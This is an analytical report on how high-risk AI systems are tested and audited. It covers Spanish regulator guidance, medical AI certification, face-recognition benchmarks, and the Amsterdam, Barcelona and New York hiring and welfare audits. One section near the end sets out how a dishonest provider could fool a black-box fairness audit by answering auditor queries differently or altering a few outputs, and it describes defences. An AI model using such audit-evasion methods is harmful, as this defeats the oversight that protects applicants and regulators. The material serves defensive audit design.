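In its guide to conformity assessment, AESIA (2025) turns the three short checks that Annex VI requires for internal control into a procedure. The provider of a CV-screening system would follow it like this:

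1. It checks that its quality management system contains each of the 13 elements in Article 17.
2. It collects all its technical documentation and checks that this covers every requirement in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It assesses whether the system meets each requirement, using whatever method suits that requirement, such as checking documents, running trials or testing the system.
4. It documents the methods it used.
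5. It has qualified staff who know the system compare the actual development process and the monitoring after sale with the documentation.
6. It keeps a full record of the procedure for the market surveillance authority.

The third step goes further than Annex VI, which only requires the provider to examine the documentation. AESIA evidently expects some providers to run the system again at this stage, but lets them decide which requirements need a test.

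The procedure also lacks a clear way to fail. AESIA writes that once the provider has carried out the checks, the assessment "will be understood to have been carried out and passed". A provider that finds a serious fault in step 3 would presumably have to fix it and start again, but it would be safer for the guide to require a written verdict on each requirement.

If a system fails an assessment by a notified body, the body refuses the certificate, and the provider cannot apply again until it has changed either the system or the documentation. Changing only the documentation is reasonable if a test report was missing, but it should not be enough if the system performed badly.

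AESIA also notes that market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take sandbox reports into account, to speed up later assessments. This gives companies a good reason to take part. The quality of the sandbox's own checks also matters, because a weak simulation could make a later assessor less careful.

### What AESIA advises on testing

#### Accuracy

In its accuracy guide, AESIA (2025) tells providers to choose metrics that fit the system's intended purpose and the risks they have identified. One example is software that sorts complaints into true and false, where the main risk is that an authority will mishandle a true complaint because the software labelled it false.

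The provider in the example measures the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen false complaint a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The metric measures how well the software ranks complaints, but not how many errors it makes at the cut-off the authority uses. Suppose 500 of 10,000 complaints are false. Even software with an area of 0.95 might, at a particular cut-off, catch 425 of them but also flag 950 true complaints, so more than two-thirds of the complaints it flagged would be true.

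AESIA's example partly solves this problem because the provider also reports a confusion matrix, a table of the number of correct and incorrect results for each type of complaint. An assessor who wants to know how the software treats honest people should start with this table.

The provider in the example also collects the same number of complaints from every region, so that large regions do not dominate. This helps it compare regions, but the overall accuracy figure then counts every region equally, however many complaints each one actually files. To predict the national error rate, the provider would have to weight each region's results by its real number of complaints.

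The provider also calculates a digital fingerprint from each complaint's text to make sure that no complaint appears in both the training and the test data. This method detects only exact copies. If someone files the same complaint twice with one word changed, the fingerprints differ, and one version could end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

To compare models, AESIA recommends statistical significance tests and a simple baseline, such as a model that always predicts the most common answer. It also suggests a "model card", a summary of the model's results, limits and decision thresholds. The usefulness of such a card, like that of most documents an assessor reads, depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. AESIA concedes that this will be true of model cards until they are standardised.

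#### Robustness

AESIA's robustness guide describes a six-step cycle. The provider sets its robustness requirements and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results against the metrics, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider repeats the cycle from an earlier step until it is.

For the complaints software, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces 5% of the words in each at random (ten words in a 200-word complaint), and checks how far the results change. The test costs little to run and could reveal whether the software relies on a few keywords. But a random replacement can remove the word "not" or change "stolen car" to something else, in which case a different result might be correct. People would need to read a sample of the altered complaints to find out how many kept their meaning.

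A second difficulty is that AESIA allows the provider to add metrics, rethink the experiments or change how it collects data after a failed test. These changes are normal in development, but the final test must meet Article 9's rule on thresholds set in advance, so the provider should keep some test data unused until then.

AESIA uses "verification" much as the draft risk management standard does, for checks that do not require running the system on real data. It uses "validation" for tests that require this.

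#### Monitoring

In the promotion example, it is hard to tell whether the software was right to pass someone over. AESIA's monitoring guide suggests a control sample, in which the human resources team decides on some employees without the software and the provider compares the software's results with the team's decisions. Retraining on this sample can also stop the software from learning only from its own past results. But the comparison has the same weakness as a comparison with past hiring decisions, because software that repeats the team's mistakes will score well.

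The guide also contains a mistake that shows how hard it is to report test results clearly. AESIA suggests telling managers that "96% accuracy" means that, of every 100 employees the software recommended for promotion, 96 deserved it. This figure is the software's precision, not its accuracy. The confusion may come from Spanish, which uses *precisión* for both. AESIA warns that the figure leaves out errors among employees who were not recommended, but a manager could still compare it with another product's accuracy and draw the wrong conclusion.

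AESIA lists an independent evaluation as part of the monitoring plan only "if possible". Without one, the provider would choose the indicators, run the periodic tests and judge the results itself.

### Medical AI

The medical device sector has more experience, because notified bodies already assess AI in devices. Team-NB, the European association of these bodies, explains in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members treat AI as device software and assess it against the safety and performance requirements of device law. It expects the AI Act to cause mainly administrative and legal difficulties, since manufacturers and assessors already know the technical work. Team-NB has an interest in presenting its members as ready, but they have a longer record with AI than any other certifiers under EU product law.

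AESIA's guide describes how such an assessment runs in Spain, which has a single notified body for medical devices. The manufacturer applies for an assessment of its quality management and sends in its technical documentation, sorted into prescribed folders. The notified body often turns an application away at the start because it can see that the product would fail. From application to approval, the process has taken 6 to 12 months on average and now takes up to 18. (The English version of the guide blames the AI Act for the delay. This is probably a slip for the Medical Device Regulation, since the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.)

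After approving a device, the notified body audits the manufacturer every year, makes unannounced visits and reviews the certificate every five years. A significant change in the device's design or purpose requires a new assessment.

#### What the assessors ask for

Germany's notified bodies have written a shared questionnaire on AI in medical devices, and Team-NB adopted a version of it in 2024. The questionnaire covers the product from the first plans to its use on patients. Assessors ask, for example, what qualifications the people who labelled the data have, how the manufacturer kept the training and test data apart, and why it chose its quality criteria. They can answer most of these questions from documents and interviews.

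In the questionnaire, the notified bodies also say they do not consider devices that keep learning in use certifiable unless the manufacturer ensures that they stay within the limits it has validated. This is close to the AI Act's rule on planned changes but stricter in tone, because the manufacturer must first overcome a presumption against its product.

In June 2025, the EU's coordination group for medical devices and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, published joint guidance on applying medical device law alongside the AI Act. A manufacturer can keep one quality management system and one set of technical documentation for both. For example, the existing risk file for an insulin pump that calculates doses could also cover the risk that the software works less well for some groups of patients. The guidance predates the Digital Omnibus, so manufacturers have to check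 its details against the amended text.

#### When the notified body runs the software

Team-NB says that a notified body "may" test a device itself, or commission someone else to, if the documentation does not provide clear evidence that the device complies with the AI Act. This is weaker than Annex VII, which uses "shall". Team-NB also believes notified bodies could inspect source code under Article 74(13), but that article gives the power to market surveillance authorities.

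The bigger obstacle is a practical one, the shortage of independent test data. Suppose a manufacturer tests software for finding lung tumours on 3,000 scans from two hospitals that use the same brand of scanner. An assessor who reads the report can spot the gap, but to find out whether it matters, they need scans from other hospitals and other scanners, with reliable diagnoses, that the manufacturer has never had. Team-NB calls this shortage a critical challenge. It hopes the European Health Data Space, a planned system for sharing health records, will help, but does not expect it to be ready in time.

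Assessors also have difficulty getting access to the manufacturer's own data. Both sides need secure connections and data protection agreements before an assessor can see patients' records, and Team-NB warns that these requirements may be too demanding in practice. An assessor might then have to rely on the manufacturer's description of the data.

### Biometrics

Outsiders test the system itself more often in face recognition than in any other field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing evaluation in which developers submit software that NIST staff can operate without seeing the source code. NIST tests every product on the same images, which the developers do not have, and publishes the error rates.

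A laboratory that wants to compare demographic groups proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It collects at least two images of each person and records their sex, age and ethnic group or country of birth.
2. It has the software compare pairs of images. Some pairs show the same person and others show different people. The software gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It sets a threshold above which a score counts as a match, for example the score that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people exceeds.
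4. It keeps that threshold fixed and counts, for each group, the false matches between different people and the misses between images of the same person.

The laboratory should compare people within each group as well as across groups. Software seldom confuses a young woman with an old man, so a test of random pairs would overstate the software's accuracy.

This design produces a lot of evidence from few people. With 1,000 people, a laboratory can form 499,500 pairs of different people, and if the system falsely matches one pair in 10,000, the laboratory would expect about 50 false matches. The pairs are not independent, because one person with a common type of face can cause many of the errors, so the uncertainty is larger than the number of pairs suggests. The same method doesn't work for CVs, because every additional case needs another applicant and another human judgement.

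NIST's best-known study of demographic differences, from 2019, covered 189 algorithms. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates mostly differed by less than a factor of three. Some algorithms showed much smaller gaps than others, so buyers could avoid the worst ones.

#### The British police database

A more recent test shows that an average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to compare a suspect's photograph with images in a national database, and the government published the results in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a supposed match. At one of the lower match thresholds, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and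 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

An assessor who looked only at ethnicity would have missed the difference between Black men and Black women, and one who looked only at the overall rate might have missed the problem altogether. The threshold matters just as much. Police chiefs raised it after learning of the bias, but restored the lower setting when forces complained about losing leads. According to police documents reported by the *Guardian*, the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14% at the higher setting. The laboratory could measure the errors at each setting, but could not decide how many false leads were acceptable or who should bear them.

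Such a test also does not cover the whole system. An officer is supposed to check each suggested match, but the laboratory's figures do not measure how often officers reject wrong matches. The results also depend on the images used, so they would be a poor guide to how the stadium software in the earlier example performs.

### Other trials

Spain had the only working AI sandbox in the EU in August 2025, according to a count cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Five other member states were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any. The count is more than a year old, and more sandboxes may have opened since.

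It is also unclear how much testing future sandboxes will involve. In a report on a pilot project, ZEVEDI (2026), a German centre for research on digitalisation, writes that a sandbox can help authorities learn, promote innovation, allow tests under real conditions, or provide an environment for training and validating a system. It leaves open which of these functions will characterise sandboxes under the AI Act. A company could therefore get measured error rates from one sandbox and little more than legal advice from another.

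Researchers in Luxembourg have tried to make the technical part more uniform. In *The Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) propose a software framework with a shared library from which a company and an authority can choose tests that suit the product. If two countries used the same tests, their results would be easier to compare, but the authorities would still have to agree on what counts as a good result.

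Germany's MISSION KI, a publicly funded project, developed a voluntary quality standard mainly for AI that is not high-risk. Its trials can show whether companies find such a standard workable. They are less useful for predicting how a high-risk assessment would go, because a company may have to defend its evidence to an authority.

### Who runs the system?

The three main cases differ most in who operates the software during the assessment.

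| | Spanish sandbox | Medical AI | Face recognition at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The companies, with expert advice | Mostly the manufacturer | The laboratory |
| What the assessor works from | Documentation and the companies' simulations | Documentation, interviews and site visits | The software itself and images the developer has not seen |
| Time | About 14 months | Up to 18 months in Spain | Continuing |
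| Cost to the company | None for taking part | The manufacturer pays the notified body | No fee |
| What the public learns | General guides | For most devices, little about the tests | Error rates for each product |

All three rely on written criteria, documented results and a threshold that someone has to choose. In the first two, an outsider mainly judges whether the company's tests were good enough, while at NIST the outsider produces the results.

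The law explains only part of this difference, since notified bodies can already demand more tests or run their own. Face recognition is also easier to test because testers know whether two photographs show the same person. All the products perform the same task and give the same kind of output, so a laboratory can spread the cost of one image collection over hundreds of products. Medical AI has reliable answers for some tasks, but each type of device needs different data. For CV screening, even experienced recruiters disagree about who is qualified.

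That does not rule out independent tests of hiring software. A public body could collect several thousand CVs for common occupations, have several recruiters judge each one, keep the collection secret and run competing products on it. It would have to replace the CVs regularly and report how often the recruiters disagreed. The results would let an authority check whether a provider's reported miss rate is plausible, though they would not show how a product works for a particular employer. Without such a collection, an assessor who doubts the provider's figures has to start by finding applicants. This is so slow and expensive that assessors usually read the report instead.

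## What have audits of hiring and welfare systems found?

Some outsiders have examined hiring and welfare systems using real applicants' results. None worked under the AI Act, which will leave most of these systems to internal control. But their audits are good evidence of what a provider's own tests can miss.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to take over the first check of welfare applications from staff, who passed doubtful cases to an investigator. The investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. These details come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a 2025 analysis by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. They worked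 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, according to the Pulitzer Center.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, none of which directly stated gender or ethnicity, and sent everyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city trained it on past investigations, which differed a lot from ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could learn the prejudices of the people who had assigned it.

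#### The test before the pilot

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation without good cause harms people. The table compares this measure with three others for the original model.

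| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flags (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. With base rates this different, no realistic correction could make all four measures equal across the two groups. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, these base rates would be wrong as well.

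By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The staff had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

#### The correction

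The city corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate.

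The city did not try to correct other biases, and some got worse. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and the reweighting widened that gap. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last measure in the table also grew.

#### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, and the people it flagged faced real investigations. The bias had reversed, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city also investigated more people instead of fewer, and was hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In late November 2023, it announced that it would shelve the project.

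Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. A model trained on data in which most people were suspect will flag too many ordinary applicants, and a higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part, because three months is a short time. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 women and 82 men from groups of equal size, the difference would also be 22%, and chance alone could account for it. The city could not compare the model with its staff on the same applications because the model had completely replaced the staff. It could have avoided this by leaving a random sample of applications to the staff.

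Amsterdam had good reasons to expect success because it had chosen an explainable type of model, consulted academics and tested for bias. But a council of welfare recipients that the city also consulted sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city had promised in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and it stopped when the results were poor.

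Under the AI Act, such a model would probably be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. Amsterdam would be both its provider and its deployer. The reweighted model met the fairness criterion the city had chosen, so the city could have used that result to support its own declaration of conformity. If the city had instead run the pilot as a real-world test under Article 60, it would have needed the applicants' consent.

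### Barcelona's job agency

Amsterdam mainly tested its model, while an audit in Barcelona followed job seekers through the whole process in which the software was used. The Barcelona audit found differences that testing the software alone could have missed.

Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, connects job seekers with employers. Its analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency cooperated, but neither she nor the agency could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates.

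She compared men and women at each stage and then split the results by salary, type of contract, sector and age. Overall, there was little to see. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
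| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |

The data also included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

The audit could not establish who or what caused the differences. The records did not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so some of the gaps may have been justified. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The results are also less certain than they look, because one person could appear in many pairings.

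The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented change to the model. The share of all candidates shortlisted also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would narrow the gap in percentage points even if the ratio between the two rates stayed the same. But if there were about as many male as female candidates, that ratio also improved, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell concludes that hiring systems need continuous monitoring. She founded Eticas, an audit firm that could benefit from such a rule, but her figures do show that an audit can go out of date within five years.

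The AI Act would divide responsibility for this process. TalentClue's developer could test its search function thoroughly and still not know which search terms the analysts chose or whom they left out.

### New York's compulsory bias audits

Barcelona Activa and Amsterdam voluntarily let outsiders examine their systems, but New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, makes independent audits compulsory. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have had it audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

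#### What the auditors measure

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The law calls the result the "impact ratio". For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups cover sex, race and their combinations, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.5 satisfies the audit requirement, although the employer could still be breaking discrimination law.

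The median can be misleading because few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women have a quarter of men's chance of an interview.

The city also lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide discrimination at any one of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games and had tried to remove bias from each of its models. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. The pooled figures matched earlier research by pymetrics, which had found no differences large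 enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

#### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audit results. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Wright and colleagues had earlier searched 391 employers and found audits for about 5%.

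Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they analysed. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in the reports they examined were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each of those reports contained about 30 ratios, so many reports could include at least one below 0.8.

The law allows auditors to use invented data if there is not enough real data. Some auditors used invented data that made the results meaningless. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

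Even with real data, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the applicants in the most selected group, giving an impact ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 (if the tool rejected them all) to 1.2 (if it selected them all). Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever they could and found that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. Their assumption that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group is extreme. When they instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

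#### How employers could decide the law did not apply

The first proposal for the law would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final version covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that bases half of its decision on a CV score and half on an interview could therefore argue that the law does not apply.

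Outsiders cannot check how much weight an employer gives to a score. When they find no audit on an employer's website, they cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or does not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell describes all 391 employers in their study as covered by the law, but nobody knows how many were, because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

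#### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department enforcing the law found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

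The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period reviewed, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

Six months earlier, the department's head had explained some of its difficulties to the City Council. According to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. After the audit, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement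 under a new commissioner, who has more staff and a new research division. The first two years may therefore be a poor guide to how the law will work in future.

#### Comparison with the AI Act

| | Local Law 144 | AI Act, for CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty falls on | The employer | The provider |
| Who carries out the assessment | An independent auditor | The provider |
| What it covers | Differences by sex and race | Accuracy, robustness, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias |
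| Measure | Set by the city | Chosen by the provider |
| Pass mark | None | Chosen by the provider in advance |
| When | Every year | Before sale and after a substantial modification, with monitoring in between |
| What the law covers | Depends on how much weight the employer gives the output | Depends mainly on the intended purpose |
| Who decides whether it applies | The employer | The provider, which must document and register an exemption |
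| What the public can see | A summary of the results | A database entry, but not the test reports |

The Act's tests are broader, and the Act is harder to avoid. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an employer could not avoid it by giving a ranking tool's score less weight, and a provider that claims an exemption leaves a record that an authority can check.

New York's main advantage is that employers had to post their audit results, which is the only reason Gerchick and colleagues could discover that an auditor had used random scores. Under the Act, a similar test report would stay in the provider's files unless an authority asked for it. New York's experience also suggests that an authority needs technical staff to recognise a bad report.

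### Audits without the company's help

Researchers and journalists can examine some systems without an invitation, but what they can find out depends on how they get their data.

One way to audit hiring is to send employers fictitious applications. Between 2019 and 2021, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 of them to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues report discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of the positions. The researchers did not need the companies' cooperation, but they could not tell whether a person or a program had rejected each applicant. Critics also object to deceiving employers, whose staff spend time reviewing the applications.

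Journalists have used public records requests to examine government systems. Lighthouse Reports has investigated welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries and often had to fight for more than a year to get code and data. In 2023 it published a reconstruction of a model that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for investigation. The model discriminated against people with limited Dutch, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Public records requests apply only to public bodies, so they would not have revealed how TalentClue ranks candidates.

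Data protection law limits what even a cooperative authority can share. Amsterdam released its code and documentation immediately, but could not hand over individual welfare applicants' data. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports therefore designed tests for the city to run, and received only totals for each group. They had to trust that the city had not invented the figures, though they saw no sign that it had. They also found that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor of the CV-screening system could face the same problem if Article 4a prevents the provider from sharing sensitive data.

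Private companies can refuse access or attach conditions. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues access to its data until the end of 2025 and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements about company information, but it could not edit or block their findings. Because the data covered many employers, the researchers could examine what happened to people who applied to several of them, which an audit of a single employer could not have done. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. pymetrics then ran 495 of its models on a sample of 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so the software did not rate anyone in the sample unsuitable for every job.

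About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would do the job well. Game-based tests may also behave differently from software that reads CVs.

Outside audits can lead companies to improve their products, but *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that researchers almost always build these audits by hand and run them only once. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily. The AI Act gives researchers no right of access to hiring algorithms, and Bommasani's team wants legislators to consider creating one similar to the right that the EU's Digital Services Act provides for very large online platforms.

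## How far can test results be relied on as evidence?

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening system shows in a careful test that the system leaves out fewer than 5% of qualified applicants. An authority that relies on this result a year later is making several assumptions, each of which can be false even if the test was sound. It assumes that the tester saw the same behaviour that employers see, and that employers still use the system the provider tested. It also assumes that any model the provider bought from another company still behaves as it did during the test, and that the test covered the kinds of thing the system can do.

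### What can the tester see?

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's parameters and intermediate computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data and the company's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) adds grey-box access, which is typical of a company that runs another company's model. Such a company has the logs, the model's standing instructions and records of which tools the model used, but not the parameters or training data.

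| Access | A fault it could reveal in CV screening | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A two-year career break costs an applicant ten points | Test CVs that were also in the training data |
| Grey-box | An instruction to the model to prefer "continuous careers" | A bias the model learned in training |
| Outside-the-box | The company tested only CVs in English | A fault that nobody tested for, or a false test report |
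| White-box | A hidden rule that ordinary test CVs never trigger | A faulty filter outside the model that drops CVs without dates |

Black-box access is enough to prove a fault such as the penalty for a career break, but it is less useful for showing that a fault is absent or explaining why one occurs. White-box access could help with both, but a notified body gets it only as a last resort, and *AI Forensics* notes that model size and the available tools limit white-box analysis.

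The auditor also needs access to the right version of the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the deployed product, with all its safeguards in place, separately from the model's parameters, along with test data, scoring rules and logs of the model's outputs. The list is for audits of the largest AI developers. An auditor of hiring software could manage with less, but should still test the product that employers use and not a development copy.

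According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. If the CV-screening company rents its language model from a supplier, even the company's own engineers have only partial (grey-box) access to the model.

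### Could a provider answer an auditor differently?

An auditor who queries a system has to trust that employers would get the same answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) therefore separates two questions, whether the system is fair and whether the provider is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) summarises research on how a dishonest provider could manipulate a black-box audit. The provider could give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions, offer a biased sample as evidence, or treat the auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. This research doesn't measure how often providers do these things.

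A provider could mislead an audit by changing only a few answers. According to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), two altered answers can hide a gap of one percentage point in an audit with 400 queries split equally between two groups. Each group has 200 queries, so changing one answer moves its selection rate by half a point. If the true selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the auditor accepts a gap of up to five points, the provider could pass by changing six rejections in the second group to acceptances, which would raise its rate to 25%.

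As a defence, the same work proposes that the auditor include some queries whose honest answers they already know from another source. For the CV-screening system, a cooperating employer could run 100 of the 400 CVs through its normal account. If the provider altered six answers without knowing which CVs the employer had, the auditor would have about an 82% chance of catching at least one. If the employer ran only 40 CVs, the chance would be about 47%. If the system's scores vary between runs, the auditor must first measure this variation, or they might accuse an honest provider.

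*Robust ML Auditing* points out that a provider can manipulate an audit more easily if it receives all the queries before it has to answer any. An auditor who sends the queries in stages can also use the early answers to choose later questions.

These defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* examines a provider that acts through a colluding auditor, a relevant risk when the provider pays for the audit. The defences are also of little use under internal control, where a dishonest provider could simply report false figures.

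### Is it still the system the provider tested?

Even a test result obtained honestly may no longer apply once the system has changed. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but an auditor also has to know which old results still apply after a smaller change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats this as a version of the old philosophical question of whether an object remains the same when its parts change.

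In his account, a system remains the same over time only if three things match. The first is its function, which for most high-risk systems is close to its intended purpose. The second is its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the requirements it has to meet and how the provider measures them. The third is its "trustworthiness level", or how well it meets those requirements at a given time.

Ferrario illustrates this with software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists the system is the same, but clinicians find the explanations are no longer useful. On Ferrario's account, the changed requirements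 make it a different system unless the provider had planned for these changes.

CERRE describes several changes to a hiring system that has passed its assessment for entry-level retail jobs. Applying Ferrario's comparison to them shows how much of the old evidence survives:

| Change | Does the old test still apply? | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses the system for all its vacancies | Only to entry-level retail jobs | The results for those jobs |
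| The employer retrains the model on the past year's applications | Not without a new run, because performance may shift between groups | The test plan, and the labelled CVs if the retraining did not use them |
| The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | In part, because the scores are the same but the error rates are not | The saved scores, from which it can recalculate the error rates |
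| The seller replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Not without a new run | The test plan and the labelled CVs |

The table also suggests that the problem is less serious than it first appears, because the expensive part of the first test, having people judge the CVs, does not need to be repeated. The company can test a new version on the same CVs within hours, as long as it does not keep adjusting the system to them.

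CERRE notes that under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. This is harder to apply to a retrained model than to a lift with a new door, because any of the model's scores may have changed, and the company usually has to run the tests to find out.

Ferrario worries that comparing every measure separately would trigger new assessments over trivial fluctuations. He proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one overall level, and requiring a new assessment only when the system moves to a different level. This would be practical, but a combined score can hide a serious change. Suppose the level depends on the average of accuracy and the selection-rate ratio between two groups, and both are 0.90. If accuracy rises to 0.96 and the ratio falls to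 0.84, the average is still 0.90, although the system now treats one group worse. Ferrario would have providers disclose and justify their weightings, which would make such a trade-off visible but would not prevent it.

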